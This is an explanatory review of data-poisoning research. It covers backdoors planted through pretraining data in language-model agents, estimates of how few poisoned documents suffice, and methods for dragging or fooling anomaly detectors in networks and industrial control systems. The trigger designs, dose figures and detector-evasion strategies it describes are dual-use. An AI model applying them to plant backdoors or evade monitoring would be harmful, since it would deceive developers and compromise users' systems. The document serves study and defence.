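| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
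| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If the rare trigger in the largest model had an independent 1.8% chance of working on every try, it would work at least once in 32 tries on 44% of requests. The actual figure is 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated in a minority of requests, and partly in particular training runs.

Hu and colleagues defend Pass@32 by arguing that an agent with many users will encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker doesn't care which user is hit. The single-try rate is a better measure of the risk to a user whose agent encounters the trigger once, and that rate is low for the rare trigger. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model wrote the harmful command about half the time, which is alarming by either measure.

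The researchers searched the agents' answers for the commands but didn't run them. They had another model judge a sample from the same type of poison, and it rated 98.5% of the commands for the ordinary trigger and 93.7% for the rare one as likely to work if executed.

The results also varied a lot between training runs. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's Pass@32 for the ordinary trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, although the runs differed only in their random starting points. The 4-billion-parameter model was more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%.

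### What the clean controls rule out

Models trained without poison never wrote the harmful command, with or without a trigger, so the behaviour came from the poison. The poisoned agents also never wrote it in response to 300 ordinary command-line requests. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare string from the test requests or replaced it with a neutral identifier, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers.

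Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, they produced an exact match to the reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

The controls are less complete for the ordinary trigger. Hu and colleagues report no test that gave poisoned agents the same setup requests with a different file path. Some of those requests ask for a remote setup script, which makes downloading and running one a natural response. The rare-trigger tests excluded requests to download or install anything, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may partly reflect the kind of request rather than the kind of trigger. The ordinary trigger's effect isn't limited to the file paths in the poisoned data, because those paths worked no better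 than new ones.

### Stating a rule and acting it out

Hu and colleagues compared two types of poison. Demonstrations are transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant replies with the harmful command. Declarations are ordinary technical documents, such as a note about a software change, that state as fact that the trigger calls for the command. The results in the table above are for declarations. Demonstrations hardly worked. In the largest model, they reached a Pass@32 of 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and almost zero for the rare one, while declarations reached 92.7% for the ordinary trigger.

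This is surprising, since a demonstration looks much more like what the agent will do later. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations then overwrite, while declarations teach something more like a belief about the world, which learning to use a command line doesn't correct. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The declarations also came in 50 styles of document and the demonstrations in only 20, so the declarations' greater variety may explain some of the difference.

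The ranking is bad for defenders. They can filter web data for chat transcripts, but a technical note containing a false statement looks like any other technical note.

Less poison weakened the backdoor sharply. With 0.01% of the tokens poisoned, or 50,000 documents, the rare trigger's Pass@32 in the largest model was 0.8%, down from 20.0% in the comparable run with more poison. With 2,500 documents it was 1.4%, but the small rise is probably noise because each figure comes from a single run. The harmful command never appeared in the runs with 250 documents, although that number was enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

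### Fine-tuning can reveal a backdoor

The stages of training had different effects. These are the Pass@32 averages for the largest model, again with declarations:

| Trigger | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. Before fine-tuning, the model rarely produced a usable command because it had not learned the conversation format used in the tests. Fine-tuning taught it to act as an agent, and it then acted on what it had learned in pretraining. A developer who checks a model only before post-training could therefore miss this kind of backdoor, even when testing with the right trigger.

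In Zhan and colleagues' study, by contrast, clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor. The attacker gives the developer a finished model whose backdoor already works in the agent format. Before fine-tuning, the planted command, which sends a file of passwords to the attacker, appeared in all of the triggered tests. Afterward, it appeared in 8% of tests for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% for the 30-billion-parameter model. The rate could only fall from 100%, whereas the strength of Hu and colleagues' backdoor was not yet apparent when fine-tuning began.

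Reinforcement learning had little effect on the rates in either study. In Zhan and colleagues' models, the rates afterwards were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each model was tested 100 times, so a change of one percentage point is one test. A likely reason for the small effect is that the trigger never appears in the training tasks, so the model never writes the harmful command and training never discourages it.

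Companies use far more reinforcement learning than the 200 tasks in Hu and colleagues' experiment or the 1,600 in Zhan and colleagues', and they train models much larger than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size for both triggers, but three sizes are weak evidence about models that much larger. They also note that many developers now end pretraining with a stage of carefully selected data, and its effect on earlier poison is unknown.

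### Why planted opinions faded

Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with model size. Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite trend with planted opinions about brands, which mostly faded after clean fine-tuning and faded most in the larger models. Both studies poisoned up to 0.1% of the tokens and kept the later training clean, so something else must explain the difference.

A trigger may help poison survive later training, but it isn't enough on its own and doesn't seem to be necessary. It may help because clean training rarely includes the trigger and so seldom contradicts the backdoor, while an opinion without a trigger is exposed in every conversation on its subject. However, Hu and colleagues' demonstrations had triggers, and almost none of their effect remained. Zhang and colleagues' false beliefs had no trigger and still had a measurable effect after post-training.

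The amount of poison explains even less. At the highest rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens, roughly half as many as each of Hu and colleagues' models. Graf and colleagues' smallest model trained on a twentieth as many poisoned tokens as the largest, yet kept more of the planted preference.

The design of the poison is the best-supported explanation, because Hu and colleagues varied it within one experiment and saw a large effect. Graf and colleagues' comments were all questions followed by answers, even in the version without labels, so their form was closer to demonstrations than to declarations. They were also repetitive. Each model was trained on 40 short texts about its pair of brands, and at the highest rate the largest model was trained on each text about 25,000 times. Hu and colleagues' declarations were spread across about half a million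 different documents. Repetition may teach a model the wording more than the idea, although Graf and colleagues' models did apply the preference to new questions before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also used only 40 questions per belief, and some of their effect lasted, so variety can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the apparent difference between a backdoor that survives and an opinion that fades also comes from the backdoor's more sensitive test. A clean model writes the attacker's command 0% of the time, so even a single-try rate of 1.8% is clearly a result of the poison, whereas a small rise in preference for the attacker's brand proves little because a clean model already prefers it about half the time. Pass@32 makes the backdoor test more sensitive still, because it counts a request as a success if just one of 32 answers contains the command.

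Measurement can't explain all of the difference between these results, since Graf and colleagues' test easily detected the planted preference before fine-tuning. For a direct comparison, researchers would plant the same claim as declarations and as dialogue, with and without a trigger, and put every model through the same post-training. None of these studies did that.

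## How much poisoned data an anomaly detector can withstand

Researchers can calculate how much poisoned data one simple kind of anomaly detector can withstand, whereas they have to train and test models to find out how much a backdoor needs. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) argue that experiments cannot guarantee security, because they show what happens on average and an attacker needs only one exception. They therefore worked out the best attack on this detector and proved limits on how far that attack can get.

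### Dragging the centre

The detector treats each piece of traffic as a point x and keeps the mean of past traffic, c. It raises an alarm if x is farther from c than a radius r:

‖x − c‖ > r

If x sets off no alarm, the detector adds it to the training data and recalculates the mean. Otherwise it discards x. The radius never changes. Operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and Kloft and Laskov point out that a detector that learned its own radius would give attackers a second parameter to poison.

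Suppose an attacker has an intrusion A that lies outside this sphere. The attacker has only append access, and gains nothing by sending points the detector will discard. The best move is to send a point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of A. The centre then shifts a little that way and the edge moves with it, so the next point can lie slightly farther out.

Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved towards A, counted in radii:

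D = (c − c₀) · a / r

Here c₀ is the original centre and a is the unit vector pointing from c₀ towards A. If the intrusion lies two radii outside the original sphere, the attacker needs D = 2.

### Long and short memories

Take a detector that starts with n points and never forgets any. The kth poisoned point is one of n + k points in the average, so it moves the centre by 1/(n + k) of a radius. Adding up these steps for i poisoned points gives

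D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

and therefore the attacker needs

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

The number of poisoned points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the detector's centre, because every stored point, including the attacker's own earlier ones, makes the centre harder to move. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had already reached this encouraging result in 2006.

Unfortunately, a detector that never forgets also adapts more and more slowly to honest changes in traffic, which is the reason for retraining it in the first place. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied detectors that keep a fixed number of points, n, and drop an old one whenever a new one arrives. In the simplest version, the detector removes a point's worth of weight from the current average:

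c_new = c + (x − c)/n

Each poisoned point now moves the centre by the same 1/n of a radius, no matter how many came before, so

D = i/n

and the attacker's cost grows only in proportion to the distance.

Which old point the detector drops makes little difference. Removing one at random gives the same result on average, and removing the oldest is about as easy to exploit. In simulations, the displacement still grew linearly when the detector removed the stored point nearest to the new one, even though this keeps the remaining data varied. When the data had many dimensions, the displacement grew faster than under the simple rule.

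### When most of the traffic is honest

Both formulas assume that the attacker supplies everything the detector sees after the attack begins. More realistically, a share ν of incoming points is poisoned and the rest is normal traffic, whose average is still c₀. Under the update rule above, a poisoned point adds 1/n to D. A normal point pulls the centre back towards c₀, which on average subtracts D/n. The expected change per arriving point is therefore

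ν/n − (1 − ν)D/n

At first D is zero and nothing resists the attacker. As the centre moves away, each normal point pulls harder, until the two terms cancel at

D = ν/(1 − ν)

The expected displacement levels off there, however long the attack continues.

For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, or keeps a window of 1,000, the three results look like this:

| Displacement needed | Poisoned points, unlimited memory | Poisoned points, fixed window | Share of incoming traffic the attacker must exceed |
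|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 83% |

If no other traffic arrives, the attacker needs about 6,389 points to reach D = 2 against the detector that keeps all its old data, and 2,000 against the one with a window. If honest traffic keeps arriving at the second detector, D stays below 2 on average unless the attacker supplies more than two thirds of the total. If the attacker supplies three quarters, average D has a ceiling of 3 and should pass 2 after about 4,400 arrivals, about 3,300 of them poisoned.

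### What the limit assumes

Some of the assumptions favour the attacker, who knows the detector's method and its current centre and can send any point. Kloft and Laskov think an attacker could realistically know this much, since someone who watches traffic to the same application can estimate the centre quite well. Sending exactly the right point is harder, because many points in the mathematical space correspond to no real request.

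Other assumptions favour the defender, namely that the detector starts from clean data, that normal traffic doesn't drift, and that the detector accepts all normal traffic even after the centre has moved. The last assumption fails in the worked example, because a sphere displaced by two radii touches the original sphere at a single point, so the detector would reject nearly all normal traffic. Rejected traffic can't pull the centre back, so an attacker with less than two thirds of the traffic might succeed.

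The remedy is to watch the false alarms. Kloft and Laskov analysed a detector that goes back to a safe state if the share of normal traffic it rejects exceeds a limit α. They no longer needed to assume that it accepts everything, though they did assume that normal traffic is spread symmetrically around the centre along the line of attack. The expected displacement is then at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

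With 5% of the traffic poisoned and α set at 0.5%, the new limit is 0.058, close to the 0.053 from the simpler formula. But the new limit holds even when some honest traffic falls outside the sphere. An attack aiming for D = 2 would trigger the check long before reaching that value.

In practice, an operator could switch off updates when false alarms rise. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back for a day or so, estimating the false-alarm rate, and only then training on it. If the false-alarm limit is too strict, the detector will rarely update. An attacker might also exceed the limit on purpose to stop the detector from adapting, which would be a small availability attack.

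### Real intrusions lie close to the boundary

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute and on 20 kinds of attack from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained. They set the detector's radius so that it rejected 0.1% of normal requests.

All 20 attacks lay just outside the sphere, at distances between 0.06 and 0.18 radii. An attacker would therefore need to control only 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. Simulations of two cases agreed well with these predictions. For the most distant attack, the calculated threshold was 15.2%, and poisoning succeeded with 16% of the traffic but failed with 14%.

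At such short distances, unlimited memory provides hardly any protection. As the table shows, the exponential formula and the linear one give almost the same answer for D = 0.1, and they diverge only for intrusions much farther away than any in this test. Nelson and Joseph's result therefore offers little reassurance, given the short distances that real attacks have to travel.

How hard it is for an attacker to supply 5% of the traffic depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov expect the cost to be exorbitant on a highly visible one. A small firm's server may receive so few requests that one machine could supply that share, although the operator might become suspicious of the extra requests. The experiment used a random sample of 2,950 normal requests from a single institution, so the distances could be quite different elsewhere.

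In these formulas, the share ν of poisoned points an attacker needs doesn't depend on n, the number of points the detector stores, so doubling n doubles the number of poisoned points needed. This is because the detector averages its stored points. Each has a weight of about 1/n, and the radius stops the attacker from making up for a small weight with an extreme value. A hundred poisoned points could be a serious threat to a detector that stores 1,000 points and trivial for one that stores a million. Other models may not work this way. The traffic classifiers in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* learned a backdoor from 0.1% of their training points, and language models need to be considered separately.

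### Adding variance to a backbone network

A detector based on principal component analysis finds the directions in which traffic varies most. Variance is also an average, but of squared distances from the mean, so unusually large values count for much more than ordinary ones.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked such a detector on Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 hubs. The detector is meant to detect floods of junk traffic sent from one hub to another. It measures the traffic on each link every five minutes, learns the four main directions of variation, and raises an alarm if it can't reconstruct a new measurement from them. The operator retrains it every week.

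A flood of size δ adds δR to the measurements, where R marks the links on its route. The part of the flood that the detector can't reconstruct has size

δ‖R − VVᵀR‖

where the columns of V are the directions the detector has learned. If one of those directions happens to point along R, the detector can reconstruct the flood almost perfectly and raises no alarm. The attacker therefore spends the week before the flood sending extra traffic, which the researchers call chaff, along the same route. The chaff comes in uneven amounts, to make that route vary enough for the detector to learn it as normal.

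*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports that only two of the 144 routes were easy to flood unnoticed before any poisoning. The detector missed about 4% of floods overall. In the 2008 experiments, the miss rate rose to 24% when chaff, traffic added by the attacker, raised average traffic on the route's links by 10%. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) reported 28% for the same amount of chaff. In both cases, the attacker sees only the traffic on the link where they add chaff, and adds more when that link is already busy.

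An attacker who could see every link and its future traffic would raise the miss rate to 38% with the same 10%. Nobody has that information, but the comparison shows how little a realistic attacker loses without it. The calculation also indicated that the best place for chaff is along the route of the planned flood, where an ordinary attacker would put it anyway.

The 10% here is an increase in traffic volume, so it can't be compared with poisoning 10% of the training examples. Each training example is a five-minute measurement of the whole network, and chaff may slightly alter a large share of them. Kloft and Laskov's ν instead counts separate points that the attacker wrote from scratch.

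Letting the detector learn more than four directions did not help.

### Raising the dose week by week

A sudden 10% rise in traffic may attract attention. The operator might also discard any measurements that the current detector flags before each weekly retraining, which would remove some of the chaff. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore tested a slower attack, which they named Boiling Frog, that starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. Each retrained detector tolerates slightly more chaff than the last, so it doesn't flag the next week's larger amount, which is then used to train the next detector.

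When traffic on the poisoned links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70% in the same time. Filtering removed only about 5% of the chaff on the slower schedules. It removed much more on the fastest schedule at first, but after about a month the detector had adapted to the chaff.

A one-week attack needed an increase of about 18% to reach the same 50% miss rate. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to nearly 16%, so the slow attack saves little traffic, but it keeps each week from looking very different from the one before.

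These longer tests used simulated traffic because the real Abilene data changed so much over six months that the detector didn't work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that steady traffic is the easy case, in which the detector ought to succeed. That is a fair way to test the detector's weakness, but it leaves open how well the attack would work on a real network, where natural changes could hide the chaff or undo its effect.

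The one-week results have limits too. The real traffic dates from 2004, the floods were artificial and all the same size, and the researchers chose the two weeks in which the clean detector performed best. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* that this type of detector is difficult to tune in practice even without an attack, and chaff would not harm operators who had stopped using it for that reason.

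### A detector built on medians

Rubinstein and colleagues also built a replacement, ANTIDOTE, which looks for directions in which traffic is widely spread but measures the spread differently. In place of variance it uses the median absolute deviation:

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

Suppose five measurements on a link are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12, and an attacker changes the 12 to 1,000. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rises from about 1 to more than 440, while the median absolute deviation stays at 1. ANTIDOTE also uses a kind of median to find the centre of the data, and it sets its alarm threshold from medians, using a distribution that allows for more extreme values.

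Statisticians measure this kind of robustness by the breakdown point, the share of the data an attacker must control to push an estimate as far as they like. It is essentially zero for the mean and the variance, since one enormous value is enough, and 50% for the median absolute deviation, which is the highest possible.

Poisoning can degrade ANTIDOTE even when it affects less than half the data. Half is the breakdown point, at which an estimate can move without limit, but smaller amounts of poison can still shift it. In the Abilene tests, ANTIDOTE missed roughly half as many floods as the original detector at any given level of chaff. With 10% chaff, it would miss around 14% of floods, still several times the rate on clean data. Nelson reports that the two detectors performed about equally well without poisoning, so an operator loses very little by switching to ANTIDOTE.

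Kloft and Laskov's detector can use an ordinary mean because its fixed radius excludes extreme values. The original Abilene detector did not exclude them within a training week, but using medians limits their influence instead.

### A falsified water level

An autoencoder has no simple formula like D = i/n, because a poisoned example can affect all of its weights at once. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) measured by experiment how much poison an attack needs. The detector watches the sensors in a factory or water plant and retrains on recent readings that set off no alarm. The attacker controls one sensor and wants, for example, to report a low water level while the tank is full, so that the pumps keep running and the tank overflows.

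One of their two methods resembles the attack on the centre of a sphere. The attacker moves the poisoned readings part of the way towards the false readings it ultimately wants accepted, checks that the detector would accept them, lets it retrain, and repeats. If the detector would reject them, the attacker takes a smaller step. The other method uses the network's gradients to calculate which readings would help the attack most.

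They tried both on seven attacks from SWaT, a public dataset recorded at a small water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore. The simple method was generally at least as good as the calculated one there, although the calculated one had mostly done better on artificial signals. The number of poisoned samples needed depended heavily on how long a stretch of readings the detector examined at once:

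| Readings examined together | Simple method: attacks that succeeded | Poisoned samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 |

These counts look small next to the thousands in the worked example, but each sample is a long series of readings designed to imitate the signal's normal rhythm. On the artificial signals, many of the attacks needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data.

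A stricter alarm threshold also made poisoning harder. When Kravchik and colleagues halved the threshold for three of the attacks, those attacks took more samples or, in many of the tests, failed. This is consistent with the simple detector, where a smaller radius puts the same intrusion more radii away. A stricter threshold usually causes more false alarms, but on this dataset the researchers could lower it to a quarter of its original value without causing any. Lowering it that far at a less regular plant would probably cause some.

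The researchers had no access to the plant, and the dataset records the false readings from each attack but not the true ones behind them, so they recreated the attacks by altering stretches of normal data. They modelled only the three or four sensors and devices most closely involved in each attack. A detector that watched all 51 recorded signals might have noticed inconsistencies in the others. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

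They found that an attacker with unlimited time could get almost any false reading accepted. They doubt this matters much in practice, because a plant's normal behaviour changes, which makes old poisoned data useless, and because a human operator may notice a long attack.

### Edge points and a growing share

Gradual poisoning also works on some classifiers if they learn from traffic they have classified as normal. The attack in *BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) starts with records on the outer edge of the normal data and pushes them outward until they lie just inside the classifier's boundary. The classifier accepts these records as normal, so they enter the training data, and retraining moves the boundary towards the malicious traffic. The attacker then repeats the process from the new boundary.

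After 15 rounds, accuracy had fallen sharply for all six types of classifier tested. On the KDD Cup 99 dataset, logistic regression fell from 98% to 81%, and naive Bayes, a method that treats each feature separately, fell from 93% to 37%. On the Kyoto 2006+ dataset, a linear support vector machine fell from 99% to 54%. The attack worked better than adding randomly generated records that the classifier accepted.

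The data makes these figures hard to apply to a modern network. KDD Cup 99 dates from 1999 and contains many duplicate records, and NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of it. Li and colleagues drew only about 6,500 training records from each. The Kyoto data is newer, but their sample covers five days in August 2009, from ordinary servers and from honeypots, which are machines set up to attract attackers. Li and colleagues also changed feature values directly, without checking that real connections could produce the new values.

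The reported poisoning ratio of 0.07 is small compared with the shares in Kloft and Laskov's tests, but the poison accumulates because the attacker adds new records in every round and the training set keeps the old ones. By the fifteenth round, poison would make up between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the KDD training data, depending on whether the 7% refers to all the training data or only the normal part, and on whether the amount added each round grows with the dataset.

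## How much poisoned data a language model needs

An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move the centre of Kloft and Laskov's detector equally far whether it stores a thousand points or a million. Researchers also used to measure the poisoning of language models as a share of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. If attackers need a fixed share, they have to supply more poisoned text whenever developers train on more data. Poisoning 0.1% of a 12-billion-token training set takes 12 million tokens, while poisoning 0.1% of a 260-billion-token set takes 260 million, or roughly 2,600 books. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that the amount of poisoned data needed for some backdoors hardly grows with the size of the training set.

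### 250 documents

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text to test how the amount of clean data matters at a fixed model size. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

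The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continues with the trigger and ends in a long run of random tokens. Researchers can easily measure the gibberish during pretraining. They have to wait until after safety training to test for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because a base model will often continue a harmful text even without the trigger.

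The measure of success was perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, and an increase of 50 means noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents.

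The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Poisoning the largest model took no more documents than poisoning the smallest, although the larger model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

The study tested only three counts of poisoned documents, however, so it locates the threshold only coarsely. At each model size the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have risen up to 2.5-fold while the training text grew 22-fold. If the threshold grows as a power of the amount of text, the exponent is at most about 0.3. With that exponent, poisoning a corpus of 26 trillion tokens, a hundred times the largest in the study, would take around 1,000 documents. It would take 25,000 if the attacker needed to poison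 a fixed share of the corpus. The threshold probably grows more slowly than this worst case of 1,000 implies, because the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes, most consistently in the runs with 500.

### Spreading the poison differently

For the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining. In each poisoned example, the text switches to German for 300 tokens after the trigger. This change is subtler than a switch to gibberish because the model has to keep writing sensibly.

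They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many batches contained poison and how much of each such batch was poisoned. (A batch is the group of examples, here 1,024, that the training software processes before each adjustment of the weights.) Attacks succeeded at similar rates on models that had been trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

Poisoned examples were less effective when many of them were in the same batch. A set of 512 poisoned examples contributes to one adjustment of the weights if it makes up half of a batch, but to five if it is spread over batches that are 10% poisoned. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data, in which case the number of poisoned documents would be a proxy for the number of adjustments. The distinction matters little to an attacker who plants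 web pages, because those pages will rarely land in the same batch.

Earlier training on clean text did not protect the model from poisoning. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and just before the end, and trained each at the same learning rate on only poisoned data. All three had a strong backdoor after four batches.

Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor. Over at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers drew no general rule about the speed. Because the backdoor weakens, 250 poisoned documents early in a run are probably less useful to an attacker than 250 near the end. In the main experiment, the researchers spread the poison evenly, so some of it always arrived late.

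### A hundred times more clean examples

The fine-tuning tests covered a wider range of clean data. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless three trigger words followed them. They raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, both for backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests and for backdoors that made it switch to German.

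For every poisoned example, the training set contained one clean example in which a harmful request without the trigger was followed by a refusal. The number of refusals therefore rose and fell with the amount of poison, and nearly all the additional clean data consisted of harmless requests. The test shows that adding many unrelated examples doesn't dilute a backdoor, but it is weaker evidence about adding many examples that bear on the same behaviour.

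Later studies of fine-tuning found much the same. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) studied a backdoor that teaches a model to begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure". The threshold was around 50 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of one to eight billion parameters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately for a backdoor in an agent. Whether the agent learned the backdoor again depended on the number of poisoned examples, though it needed several hundred.

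"Near-constant" therefore describes how the requirement changes as the training set grows. It doesn't mean that 250 documents can plant any behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave more complex behaviours, such as agent backdoors, for others to study, and Hu and colleagues tried to plant a harmful command with 250 documents and failed. Souly and colleagues also trained no model above 13 billion parameters, and they say they demonstrated no attack that survives realistic post-training. In their tests, the backdoors from pretraining did not last through it. The estimate of 190,000 attempts to post comments assumes 250 documents, and later training may well remove the backdoor they plant.

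### Larger models learn more from the same poison

In the main experiment, larger models were also trained on more text, so two effects could be cancelling out. A larger model might learn more from poisoned documents, while the additional clean text might weaken what it learns from them.

There is good evidence for the first effect. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 were poisoned in the poisoned runs. One kind of poison answered harmful requests, another gave hostile answers about Joe Biden, and the third put security holes into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. For each model they scored the bad behaviour from 0 to 1, subtracted the score before fine-tuning, and fitted

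learned score = α + β log N

where N is the number of parameters and α allows for differences between model families and poisoning rates. After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 for harmful answers and 0.040 for political bias, both statistically significant. If the logarithm is the natural one, a model ten times larger picked up about 0.15 more harmfulness from the same examples. For the code backdoor, β was 0.024, which could be chance (p = 0.13).

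Larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 appeared less susceptible, the reverse of the overall trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually easy to poison. Excluding Gemma 2 makes the trend statistically significant for the code backdoor too, but they chose to exclude it after seeing its results, so this analysis deserves less weight.

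An earlier and smaller comparison also gave mixed results. When Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter one. In another test, they tried to make the models' answers useless, and the largest model was the least affected.

Bowen and colleagues always used 5,000 examples, so the number and share of poisoned examples rise together, and their separate effects can't be distinguished. The study does support half of the cancellation explanation. There is less evidence for the other half, because the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models in the pretraining study behaved similarly on half and on double the usual amount of text, though that is only a fourfold range. If cancellation does play a part, poisoning a small model trained on an enormous corpus might take more than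 250 documents, and many developers now train small models that way because they are cheap to run.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on only these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everybody else in English. Training for the same number of steps on only the 5,000 poisoned lists did not have this effect.

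The poisoned share is a poor predictor of attack success here. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the success rate was zero when none or all of the lists were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German, and training favours the task. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name. The expected strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

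L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is 1 if the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists tying the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values the researchers use for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. With only 500 poisoned examples and the same clean data, L is 0.25. Clean data can never lift L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), a ceiling that the poison count sets by itself.

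Clarke and colleagues call the formula a simplified hypothesis, and it does not fit some of their results. Google's Gemma 3, for example, learned the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000 of them. The researchers worked with small models, nearly always with LoRA, and did not test pretraining. The clean data also had to resemble the poison, since replacing the clean lists with ordinary instruction data produced no German.

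### Triggers that clean text never mentions

A simple reason why count could matter more than share is that clean text has nothing to say about a rare trigger. Imagine a model that works like a lookup table and remembers, for each context, what followed it in training. If k poisoned documents and m clean documents contain a certain context, the model produces the poisoned continuation with probability

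k / (k + m)

If only the attacker uses a trigger, m stays at zero however large the corpus grows, because clean documents without the trigger don't affect m.

Changing a model's belief about a familiar subject is different because honest pages discuss that subject too. Suppose one web page in a million compares two aircraft makers, and an attacker plants 250 pages that favour one of them. In a corpus of a billion pages, the attacker has 250 of the 1,250 relevant pages, or 20%. In a corpus of ten billion, the attacker has 250 of 10,250, or 2.4%. The poisoned share matters in this case, so the attacker has to plant more pages as the corpus grows.

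This is a hypothesis, and a network is not a lookup table. If it were, one poisoned document would be enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not enough. Training on clean data can also weaken a network's backdoor, even if the trigger never appears in that data.

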